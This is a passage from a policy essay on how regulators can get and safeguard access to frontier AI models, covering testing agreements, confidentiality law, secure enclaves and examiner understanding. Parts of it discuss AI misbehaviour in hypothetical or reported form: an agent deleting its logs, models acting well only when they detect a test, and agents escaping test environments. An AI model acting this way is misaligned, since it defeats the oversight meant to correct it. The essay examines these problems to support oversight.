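None of these layers gives the government access to a model or to the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

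The accord could still help a future supervisor, because internal teams and auditors produce dated reports that a supervisor with legal powers could later request. A company without such teams might have no written records to provide.

Ten days after the signing, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This requirement goes further than the accord, but a task force's announcement cannot by itself make developers liable to a fine.

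### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. The British government set it up after an international AI safety summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the major developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access before release.

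Access later became much deeper. In September 2025 OpenAI described what it had given the institute for tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The material included helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards in response.

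The institute also publishes some of its results. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

In September 2026 the White House interrupted this cooperation. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, who cites Politico. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that "they're American companies". It was the second such case for Anthropic in a month.

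The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change. In the meantime the institute could have tested the released models as a paying customer, but the filters would have been on, and it would have been too late to get any flaws fixed before release.

The reports do not suggest that either company wanted to avoid British testing. Both companies apparently complied with a request from their own government, and the institute could do nothing about it. A legal duty under British law would have strengthened the institute's position, because a developer that wants to sell in Britain would have had to weigh that duty against the political request. The choice would still have been hard, because the White House has more influence over an American company than any British regulator does.

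### What California and New York require

Some American states require developers to disclose information but do not let officials examine the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

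Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries cover models that outsiders have never used, which the EU's rules may not cover. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the test results behind it or to repeat the tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar disclosure duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers. The office could adopt practices from the department's bank supervisors, but the act does not expressly let it test a model or inspect weights.

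Both states' attorneys general can use subpoenas only when they investigate a suspected violation, and subpoenas are better suited to obtaining documents than to testing a model. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring independent audits.

### Proposals for compulsory access

Several members of Congress want the federal government to have stronger powers, but they disagree about who should do the testing.

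| Proposal | What officials would get | Who would test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz and Warner bill | Access 45 days before release | An AI Safety Board | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Power to block the release of some unsafe models | Disputed | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing and incident reports | Government and third parties | Principles published in October 2026, with no bill text |

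The bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, would have required developers to provide early access, which had been voluntary. Its 45-day access period would have included about 32 working days, enough to build some of the tools for deeper testing. But like any inspection tied to release, it would have missed problems that arose during earlier internal use.

The Senate draft would go further by letting the government stop a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court.

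If officials blocked a model, they could defend the decision in court only with good evidence that the model was unsafe. Who runs the tests therefore matters about as much as the power to block. Klobuchar says any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges".

The draft would also override state AI laws, which would spare developers from complying with different rules in each state. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating its own reporting duties, no American authority would be sure to receive incident reports or summaries of internal risks.

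Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has the broadest plan. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including safeguards against agents that escape their test environments. The government and outside organisations would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide told Roll Call that the work could be split by expertise (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). National security staff might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while an outside group might test whether agents deceive their operators.

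Continuous testing comes closest to the standing access that bank supervisors have, and it could catch problems that appear between releases. But the framework does not specify the penalties or how deeply testers could look inside a model.

Earlier in 2026 Cantwell co-sponsored a Republican bill to write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. By October she and the Republican senator Mike Rounds were urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Democrats won the Senate in November, so she could chair the Commerce Committee from January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

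### Speed, candour and delay

Voluntary agreements can start quickly. CAISI's first agreements came two years before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and officials completed the framework under the June order in about 60 days. Either side can also adjust an agreement when the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

Consent may also make developers more open. A company that wants help will explain how its safeguards work, but if it receives a legal demand, its lawyers will read every word narrowly. OpenAI's cooperation in 2025 gives this argument limited support, because the reported successes were ones that OpenAI chose to publicise. A developer with something to hide could leave it out of the agreement.

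The strongest objection to compulsory access is that it could delay releases. If four developers each released six models a year and an agency reviewed each one for 30 days, the agency would have about two models under review at any time. A small agency could fall behind, and if developers had to wait for its approval, its staff shortage would slow the whole industry.

Concern about delay is an objection to licensing more than to required access. A law can require a developer to give officials access for 45 days and then let it release the model whether or not they have finished. The delay would be predictable, and it might be close to zero if official testing began while the company was still doing its own. A law that requires approval would cause much longer delays, but only such a law could keep a dangerous model off the market until someone had checked it.

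### Coverage, staying power and independence

Compulsory access can clearly cover more developers than voluntary agreements. CAISI had announced agreements with five developers by May 2026, and Meta, which later signed the accord, was not among them. The companies most willing to cooperate are probably not the ones that most need outside testing. A new developer with a strong model and little interest in safety could ignore a request for access.

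The evidence on how long access lasts is more mixed. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of president, although the new administration renegotiated them. In October 2023 President Biden made some reporting compulsory, using an older law, the Defense Production Act, to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A duty created by executive order can end as easily as an agreement, so compulsory access would need its own statute to last.

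A tester that needs developers to invite it back also has a reason to go easy on them. At CAISI, however, the more visible threat to independence has been political. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, by contrast, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

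The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give the testers more influence and funding, but critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

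A legal right to demand models would not solve this problem. If CAISI had that right today, the White House could learn more about each model without the public learning anything. Congress would also have to require the agency to publish its findings and protect the people who write them.

A regulator can combine consent and compulsion, as the AI Office did when it made formal requests to follow up on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily. If CAISI had found the same documents insufficient, it could have asked the companies for more but not compelled them to provide it.

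## Protecting model secrets inside an agency

A developer that opens its files to an agency, whether willingly or under a legal order, has to trust the agency to keep them safe. Hackers could break into the agency's computers. A lawsuit or a request for public records could force the agency to release a document. Officials and contractors could take what they have learned to a rival developer.

### What each danger threatens

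Theft of a model's weights is the most serious, but their size makes them harder to steal than smaller secrets. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and an agency could keep that file on a computer with no network connection. A list of prompts that defeat a weapons filter, or a diagram of the computer network that holds the weights, fits in an email.

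Legal disclosure is mainly a risk for documents. A journalist or competitor would ask for test results, incident reports and correspondence with the company, and could often argue that the public has an interest in reading them. That argument would be much harder to make for a model's weights.

Staff who change jobs can remember how a developer trained its model, even though they can't memorise the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several AI companies could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, recommends limiting how many of the regulator's employees can access the weights and making them wait before they join a developer. CCIA Europe also objected that one outside expert could evaluate several competing developers for the European Commission, and the final regulation does not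 forbid this. But a ban would prevent examiners from comparing how different developers contain their models, which helps them recognise when one is careless.

### Confidentiality law in the EU and the United States

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion prevents later theft, but the Commission may want to keep evidence for a long time. Its regulation on investigations gives it five years to fine a developer. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

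Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a duty of professional secrecy. EU officials may not disclose confidential information about companies, even after they leave their posts, and the regulation extends this duty to the outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission. The duty works best against obvious leaks. If a former official advises a new employer against a method that failed elsewhere, nobody may be able to prove where the advice came from.

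In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses their job. The Act mainly covers government employees, so an agency has to require confidentiality in its agreements with contractors. A company cannot sue under the Act itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

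The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's internal test report would very probably qualify if the agency had promised to keep it private.

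The exemption may not fully cover results that the agency produces itself. If government testers find a way past a model's safeguards, they did not simply obtain that finding from the developer. Bank supervisors have a separate FOIA exemption for their examination reports, but it applies only to financial institutions. Congress could write a similar one for AI, but it would need to be narrow so that the agency could not use it to hide its own mistakes along with developers' secrets.

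### When a company's defence depends on a rival's secrets

A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, and some of that evidence may come from a competitor. Suppose the Commission accuses one developer of containing its agents poorly and relies on another developer's documents to show that better containment was feasible. The accused company needs to see those documents to challenge the comparison, but the other developer does not want a rival to learn how its system works.

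Article 9 of the regulation sets out how the Commission decides what is secret. The Commission can require the company that supplied a document to mark the secrets in it, justify each claim, and provide a redacted version with a short description of each deletion. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before it discloses anything, which gives the company time to seek an urgent court order.

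Article 8 then gives different people different levels of access to the file, but only after the Commission has sent the accused company its preliminary findings.

| Who | What they see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The accused company | Every document that the findings mention | The Commission removes business secrets |
| Named outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts | All accessible documents, without redactions | They sign terms of disclosure and use the documents only in this case or related ones under the AI Act |
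| Nobody on the company's side | Internal papers of the Commission, its scientific panel and national authorities | The Commission can still use them if it needs them to prove a breach |

The accused company hires the outside advisers and gives their names to the Commission in advance. The advisers cannot be company employees. The Commission can send them the documents electronically or require them to read the documents at its premises. In the example, an outside engineer could read how the other developer contains its agents and argue that the method would not work for the accused company's product. The company would learn that its expert disagreed, but not the details that explain why.

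This makes it harder to prepare a defence, because the expert cannot ask the company's own engineers about the secret method. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can request a redacted version for their client, or permission to bring in more people. The Commission may grant the extra access only in exceptional cases where it is essential to the defence. It can also withhold a document from the advisers altogether if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's value to the defence. A document containing a working attack on another developer's safeguards would probably justify this.

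An adviser who joins the accused company or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years afterwards must tell the Commission. The adviser must also give up the documents and continue to keep the secrets. The regulation does not forbid the move, and it sets no penalty of its own for breaking the terms. A lawyer who broke them could lose the right to practise, a risk that an engineer without a professional licence would not face.

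CCIA Europe wanted access limited to a need-to-know basis, and wanted companies to have more than a week to object when the Commission plans to disclose many documents. The final text kept the one-week limit. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation fixes this one, so a company disputing hundreds of pages may not get more time.

### The breach at the Comptroller's office

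Confidentiality laws deter officials from leaking secrets, but they do little to deter hackers in other countries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks, which hold over $16 trillion in assets. The OCC (2025) told the banks' chief executives in a letter that an intruder had used an account with administrator privileges to read its staff's email. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the agency on 11 February 2025. It confirmed the intrusion the next day and then disabled the account.

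By then the intruder had been reading the email for about 20 months. S&P Global Market Intelligence says the access began in May 2023, while SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* describes messages going back to that June. The emails included highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. The OCC's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

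Some banks learned how serious the breach was only when Bloomberg reported it in April. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. They feared that the stolen emails might describe weak points in their computer systems. Citigroup, which was under closer oversight because of an earlier order, continued to share information. A former OCC lawyer called the banks' response a breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them.

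Supervision continued because OCC examiners inside the banks could still read what they needed there. An AI agency with no staff at the developers' offices would not have that alternative. If developers stopped sending documents to the AI Office after a breach in Brussels, the Commission could threaten fines, but its officials would see very little in the meantime.

In June 2025, bank associations asked regulators to let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems and have examiners read it there, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025). They also suggested that the examiners who inspect banks' security should inspect the agencies' security too, according to American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses*. The agencies accepted much of this a year later. In the *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026),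 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC said they would consider ways to collect and store less of the most sensitive material, such as detailed results of attempts to break into a bank's network. They also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of confirming which banks it affects. Banks have only 36 hours to report a serious computer incident to their regulator, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

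### Reading documents at the company

Bank examiners can now read the most sensitive files on site or directly on the bank's systems. The bank first tells the examiners which files it considers highly sensitive. The examiners discuss the claim with the bank's managers and choose how to review the files. If they later decide they need a copy for the record, they must get their superiors' approval, and the agency may accept a redacted version.

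An AI agency could work in a similar way. The developer would give the examiner a temporary account that opens only the relevant files and expires automatically, or a room with an offline computer. The examiner would read the files, take notes, and copy only what the agency might need as evidence. To keep the developer from changing a document undetected, the examiner could record its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.

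This arrangement also limits what the law can require the agency to disclose. FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained, and in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) the Supreme Court held that it excludes data that an agency had a right to obtain but never did. The examiner's notes would still count as agency records. The disadvantage of keeping so few records is that a court or legislature may have little to review if it later asks why the agency did nothing.

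The company can also see which files the examiner opens, and could guess what the agency suspects. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* recommends going further and giving examiners summaries or samples instead of complete documents. That makes sense for employees' personal details. For safety tests, the examiner should choose the sample, because a company could otherwise leave out its worst results.

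### A controlled interface

Documents can show what a company knew, but to measure a model's activations, an examiner has to run a program on its weights. A controlled interface lets the examiner do this without receiving the weights. The developer's server checks that the test uses only permitted operations, runs it on the model and returns the results.

The interface also has to limit how much data it returns, or an examiner could copy the weights piece by piece. If it returned at most 100 megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 27 years. That cap would still allow plenty of test scores and short answers, but it would restrict research that needs large amounts of activation data.

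Because the developer runs the server, it could read the examiner's questions or substitute a different model. A controlled interface therefore gives the examiner much less protection than it gives the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the computer should be unable to read it. It can run a test without showing the weights to the examiner or the questions to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

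1. One side rents the computer and starts the enclave. This side can switch the computer off but has no other special powers over it.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. The uploads are encrypted.
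4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side can hide parts of its code, but only if software confirms that those parts use approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen. It then shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

The non-profit OpenMined, which makes the software for this process, first tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing in it was secret. The run took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

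Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August the first double-blind test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

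The model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip. Citing Nvidia's engineers, Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Developing the method has also cost far more than running it. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work in this area.

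The pilot did not fully meet its own standard because some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with open-source functions. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it could not inspect all of the code. An evaluator also has to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services also checked the signed hash. An agency should insist on a different host or on checking the signature itself.

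Someone with physical access to the computer may be able to defeat the enclave. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, and recovered secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines. A dishonest host could use such a key to certify that it was running software that it was not. Enclaves are therefore most useful in a building that neither side controls alone.

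The largest models are a further problem because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 chips to hold them. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections, and each would have to prove what software it was running. Trask and colleagues leave such clusters to future work. NIST is also researching secure evaluations with OpenMined's software.

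### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could show, without special hardware, that an answer came from a particular model. The developer first commits to the weights by giving the agency a hash of them. When the examiner sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that weights matching the hash produced it. The examiner can check the proof without learning the weights, which is why cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof.

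Such a proof would expose a developer that switched models halfway through an evaluation. It would not show that the answer was safe. It would also not show that customers use the same model, unless the developer could prove which model produced customers' answers. The developer would still see the question.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing power. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, one machine would need about ten months to prove 30,000 trials, and the largest models are many times bigger. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Charnock and colleagues also consider homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. They expect that such privacy tools will have to become more efficient before anyone can rely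 on them for very large computations.

The hash is useful by itself and takes almost no effort to produce. An agency could require developers to file one for each version of a model that they release. During an inspection, an examiner could recompute the hash on the developer's servers and confirm that it matches the one on file.

### Are agencies too insecure?

The OCC breach is good evidence for the claim that agencies are too insecure to hold developers' secrets. Protecting confidential information was central to the OCC's work, yet an outside company, rather than the OCC, noticed the intruder. A new AI agency would have less experience, and foreign intelligence services would have even more reason to attack it.

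This is a strong argument against storing weights at an agency, but a much weaker one against inspecting models, because examiners can answer most of their questions without taking the weights away. An agency might need its own copy if it suspected that a developer was tampering with tests, or if the test questions were classified. In those cases, it could keep the copy on an isolated computer for a few weeks and then destroy the storage.

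Keeping the weights at the developer would not protect what examiners write down. The intruder at the OCC read ordinary email, and an AI examiner's email might describe exactly how to get past a weapons filter. Staff could reduce this risk by keeping such details on the developer's system and emailing only a reference number, but some details will probably end up in email anyway.

If someone steals the description of a flaw in a filter, the developer can often repair the filter, though it cannot recall stolen weights. It can start the repair only once it knows about the theft, and 72 hours is a long time for a thief to have a working attack. An AI agency should therefore warn developers as soon as it suspects a breach, even before it knows whose files the intruder read.

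## What an examiner can reasonably be expected to understand

An examiner can have access to every file on a developer's offline computer and still not understand them. Burrell distinguished secrecy, lack of technical skill and complexity as obstacles to understanding. Legal powers can remove secrecy and good recruitment can supply technical skill, but much of the complexity remains even for the people who built the model. How much that complexity matters depends on what the examiner is trying to understand.

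### Mechanism, behaviour and evidence

Mechanistic understanding means knowing how a model's internals produce an output. An examiner with complete mechanistic understanding could follow a prompt through the weights and explain what each step contributed to the answer.

Behavioural understanding means knowing what the model will do under stated conditions. For example, an examiner might be able to say that the model, with its filters on, gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary chemistry questions. Most drivers have this kind of understanding of their brakes, since they know roughly how far the car will travel before it stops but could not explain how the hydraulics work.

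An examiner can also assess whether the developer's evidence and risk management support its claims. That involves finding out which version the company tested, what result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone had the authority to stop it. A bank examiner would recognise most of this work.

Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A researcher who has found the part of a model that recognises French may not know how often the model helps criminals. A tester may know the model's failure rate but not that the managers who approved the release never read the test report.

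*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. This seems right only if the regulators know a fair amount about testing. An official who cannot tell a good test from a bad one can confirm that a company held a safety meeting, but cannot judge whether the meeting had useful information to discuss.

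### What each decision requires

A supervisor can often act against a model without knowing how it works. If a version with its filters off repeatedly writes working attacks on hospital software, the model has the capability, and the supervisor can insist on strong safeguards without knowing which weights are responsible. An examiner needs to know even less about the model to order better protection for its weights, but does need to know who can copy the file and whether anyone would notice.

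Establishing that a model is safe is harder, because even a long series of tests that find no problems doesn't show what the model would do in untested conditions. Supervisors can accept that uncertainty when ordinary use resembles the tests and each failure does little harm.

More tests of the same sort would not settle whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. The developer could offer evidence from inside the model that it does not distinguish tests from real use. Or the developer could contain the model to limit the damage from bad behaviour, for example by cutting off its internet access and having a person approve any change to security software. Containment will usually be the better option for now, since an examiner can check a network connection far more reliably than a model's intentions.

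After an incident, an examiner can use emails and meeting records to investigate whether the company ignored a warning. Choosing a remedy may take some knowledge of what caused the model's behavior. For example, if an agent deleted its logs because an instruction was ambiguous, the developer can reword the instruction, but rewording would probably not help for long if training had rewarded the agent for hiding its failures.

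### Explanations for different people

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for some time that no explanation suits everybody. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. It groups people by role, including those who build a system, operate it, are subject to its decisions or examine it.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik builds on this in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021). On Zednik's account, a system is opaque to a person who lacks the facts that matter for their task. Some people need to know what the system does and why, while programmers who have to repair it also need to know how it works and where in the system the relevant step happens.

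The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from the institutions that make decisions about them. They need these for "informed self-advocacy", which means planning around an institution's rules and challenging its mistakes. A list of a model's weights would be useless for either purpose.

Suppose a city uses a language model to summarise applications for public housing, and an applicant loses a place because of a bad summary.

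| Person | What they want to know | Useful explanation | What is fair to expect of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker using the model | Can I rely on this summary? | Error rates, and the kinds of file the model gets wrong | Checking doubtful cases against the file |
| Applicant | Why did the city reject me? | The rule the city applied and the facts it used | Pointing out a wrong fact, if the city shows it to them |
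| Examiner | Did the developer have good grounds to call the model accurate enough? | Tests, raw results and the reasons for release | Tracing the claim to its evidence and repeating important tests |
| Engineer | What do I have to change? | The data, training or component behind the error | Fixing the cause, or admitting that they can't find it |

The examiner's position is awkward because part of the job is checking the explanations that everyone else receives. If the developer told the city that the model makes mistakes in 2% of files, the examiner has to find out where that figure came from.

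The roles also overlap more than the table shows. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that assume people's needs follow from their expertise, and points out that auditors may want the detail engineers use for debugging even if they lack an engineer's knowledge of machine learning. An examiner may therefore want to go through twenty individual failures but need someone to explain the file format. It's fair to expect the company to provide that help, as long as the examiner picks the failures. A company should not be able to withhold a file on the ground that the examiner would find it hard to read.

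### What developers don't understand either

A supervisor cannot reasonably expect its staff to understand a model better than the developer's own specialists do. Those specialists work in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and they have recently lowered their ambitions.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the practical need has grown. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic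 Vision for Interpretability*).

A 2024 OpenAI experiment illustrates the difficulty of understanding a model. Researchers trained a second network to rewrite GPT-4's activations as combinations of 16 million simpler features, many of which a person could recognise. When they ran GPT-4 on these more readable activations, it performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies and universities, treats the methods themselves as unfinished.

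Partial understanding can still be useful, especially after an incident. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate internal activity into text have improved enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

An examiner who cannot build such a tool can still check a conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a developer says that an agent deleted a log because it thought it was in a test. The examiner can ask the company to weaken the activity inside the model that supposedly represents this belief and run the task again. If the agent then deletes the log in 5% of runs instead of 40%, and an equally large change to unrelated activity has no effect, the explanation has real support. If the deletion rate stays the same, the developer may have found a pattern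 that accompanies the deletions without causing them.

Examiners may need evidence of this kind more often in future. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### How far experts agree

A supervisor who cannot understand how a model works internally has to judge arguments and evidence about it instead, and experts find that hard too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better, and whether AI models can predict their choices.

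Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from one to five. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

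For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. In these fairly clear cases, other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's choices about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. Fable 5 scored only 48% on a low-effort setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering.

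The 53% agreement rate can be used to estimate how accurate each researcher's judgement is. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.53 when a is about 0.62. A majority vote of three such researchers would be right about 68% of the time, so an agency could not make up for weak evidence just by adding readers.

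The reasons for disagreement are more encouraging, because an agency could address some of them. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. An agency can catch many such mistakes by having two examiners read a file separately and then compare notes. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and an agency could sometimes settle these with an experiment. In another 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. No experiment will resolve that, so someone with authority has to decide which consideration comes first.

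TASTE covers proposals for research that nobody has done yet. An examiner who reviews a developer's completed tests has more to check and would presumably do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to let one examiner, or an AI model, decide alone. Models can also be inconsistent judges, since reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

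### Reviewing a safety case

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. More than 60 pages of it cover one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with aims its developer did not intend could do serious damage. The argument has eight main claims, several with subclaims.

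One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it are worded more weakly. Such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, and also given Anthropic's assessment of the current ones. It is "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and also given how the company trained the current models.

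An examiner can see, without understanding the model's weights, that the conclusion depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the examiner starts at even odds and that each line of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four lines are independent, the odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 3⁴, or 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four would look equally good for a model that recognises when researchers are testing it, they count as little more than one line, and the probability is about 25%.

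Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. An examiner could start by asking which of the four supporting claims would still hold if this were true. The examiner should also ask what range of percentages "somewhat unlikely" means, because two readers could agree with the phrase while one has 10% in mind and the other 40%.

The company had Claude, its own model, review the assessment, and included that review. Such a review might catch inconsistencies and missing data, but given the TASTE results, a supervisor should give little weight to a model's opinion of whether the whole argument succeeds.

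### Toyota's throttle software

Expert examiners can reach very different conclusions about a program even when people wrote every line of it. On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty police officer, and three members of his family died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus accelerated out of control. Investigators concluded that a floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles, first over floor mats and then over pedals that could stick.

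Neither fault seemed to explain all the reports of sudden acceleration, and critics suspected the electronic throttle. The throttle is the valve that lets air into the engine. Older cars connect it to the pedal with a cable, but in these cars software read the pedal's position and set the valve.

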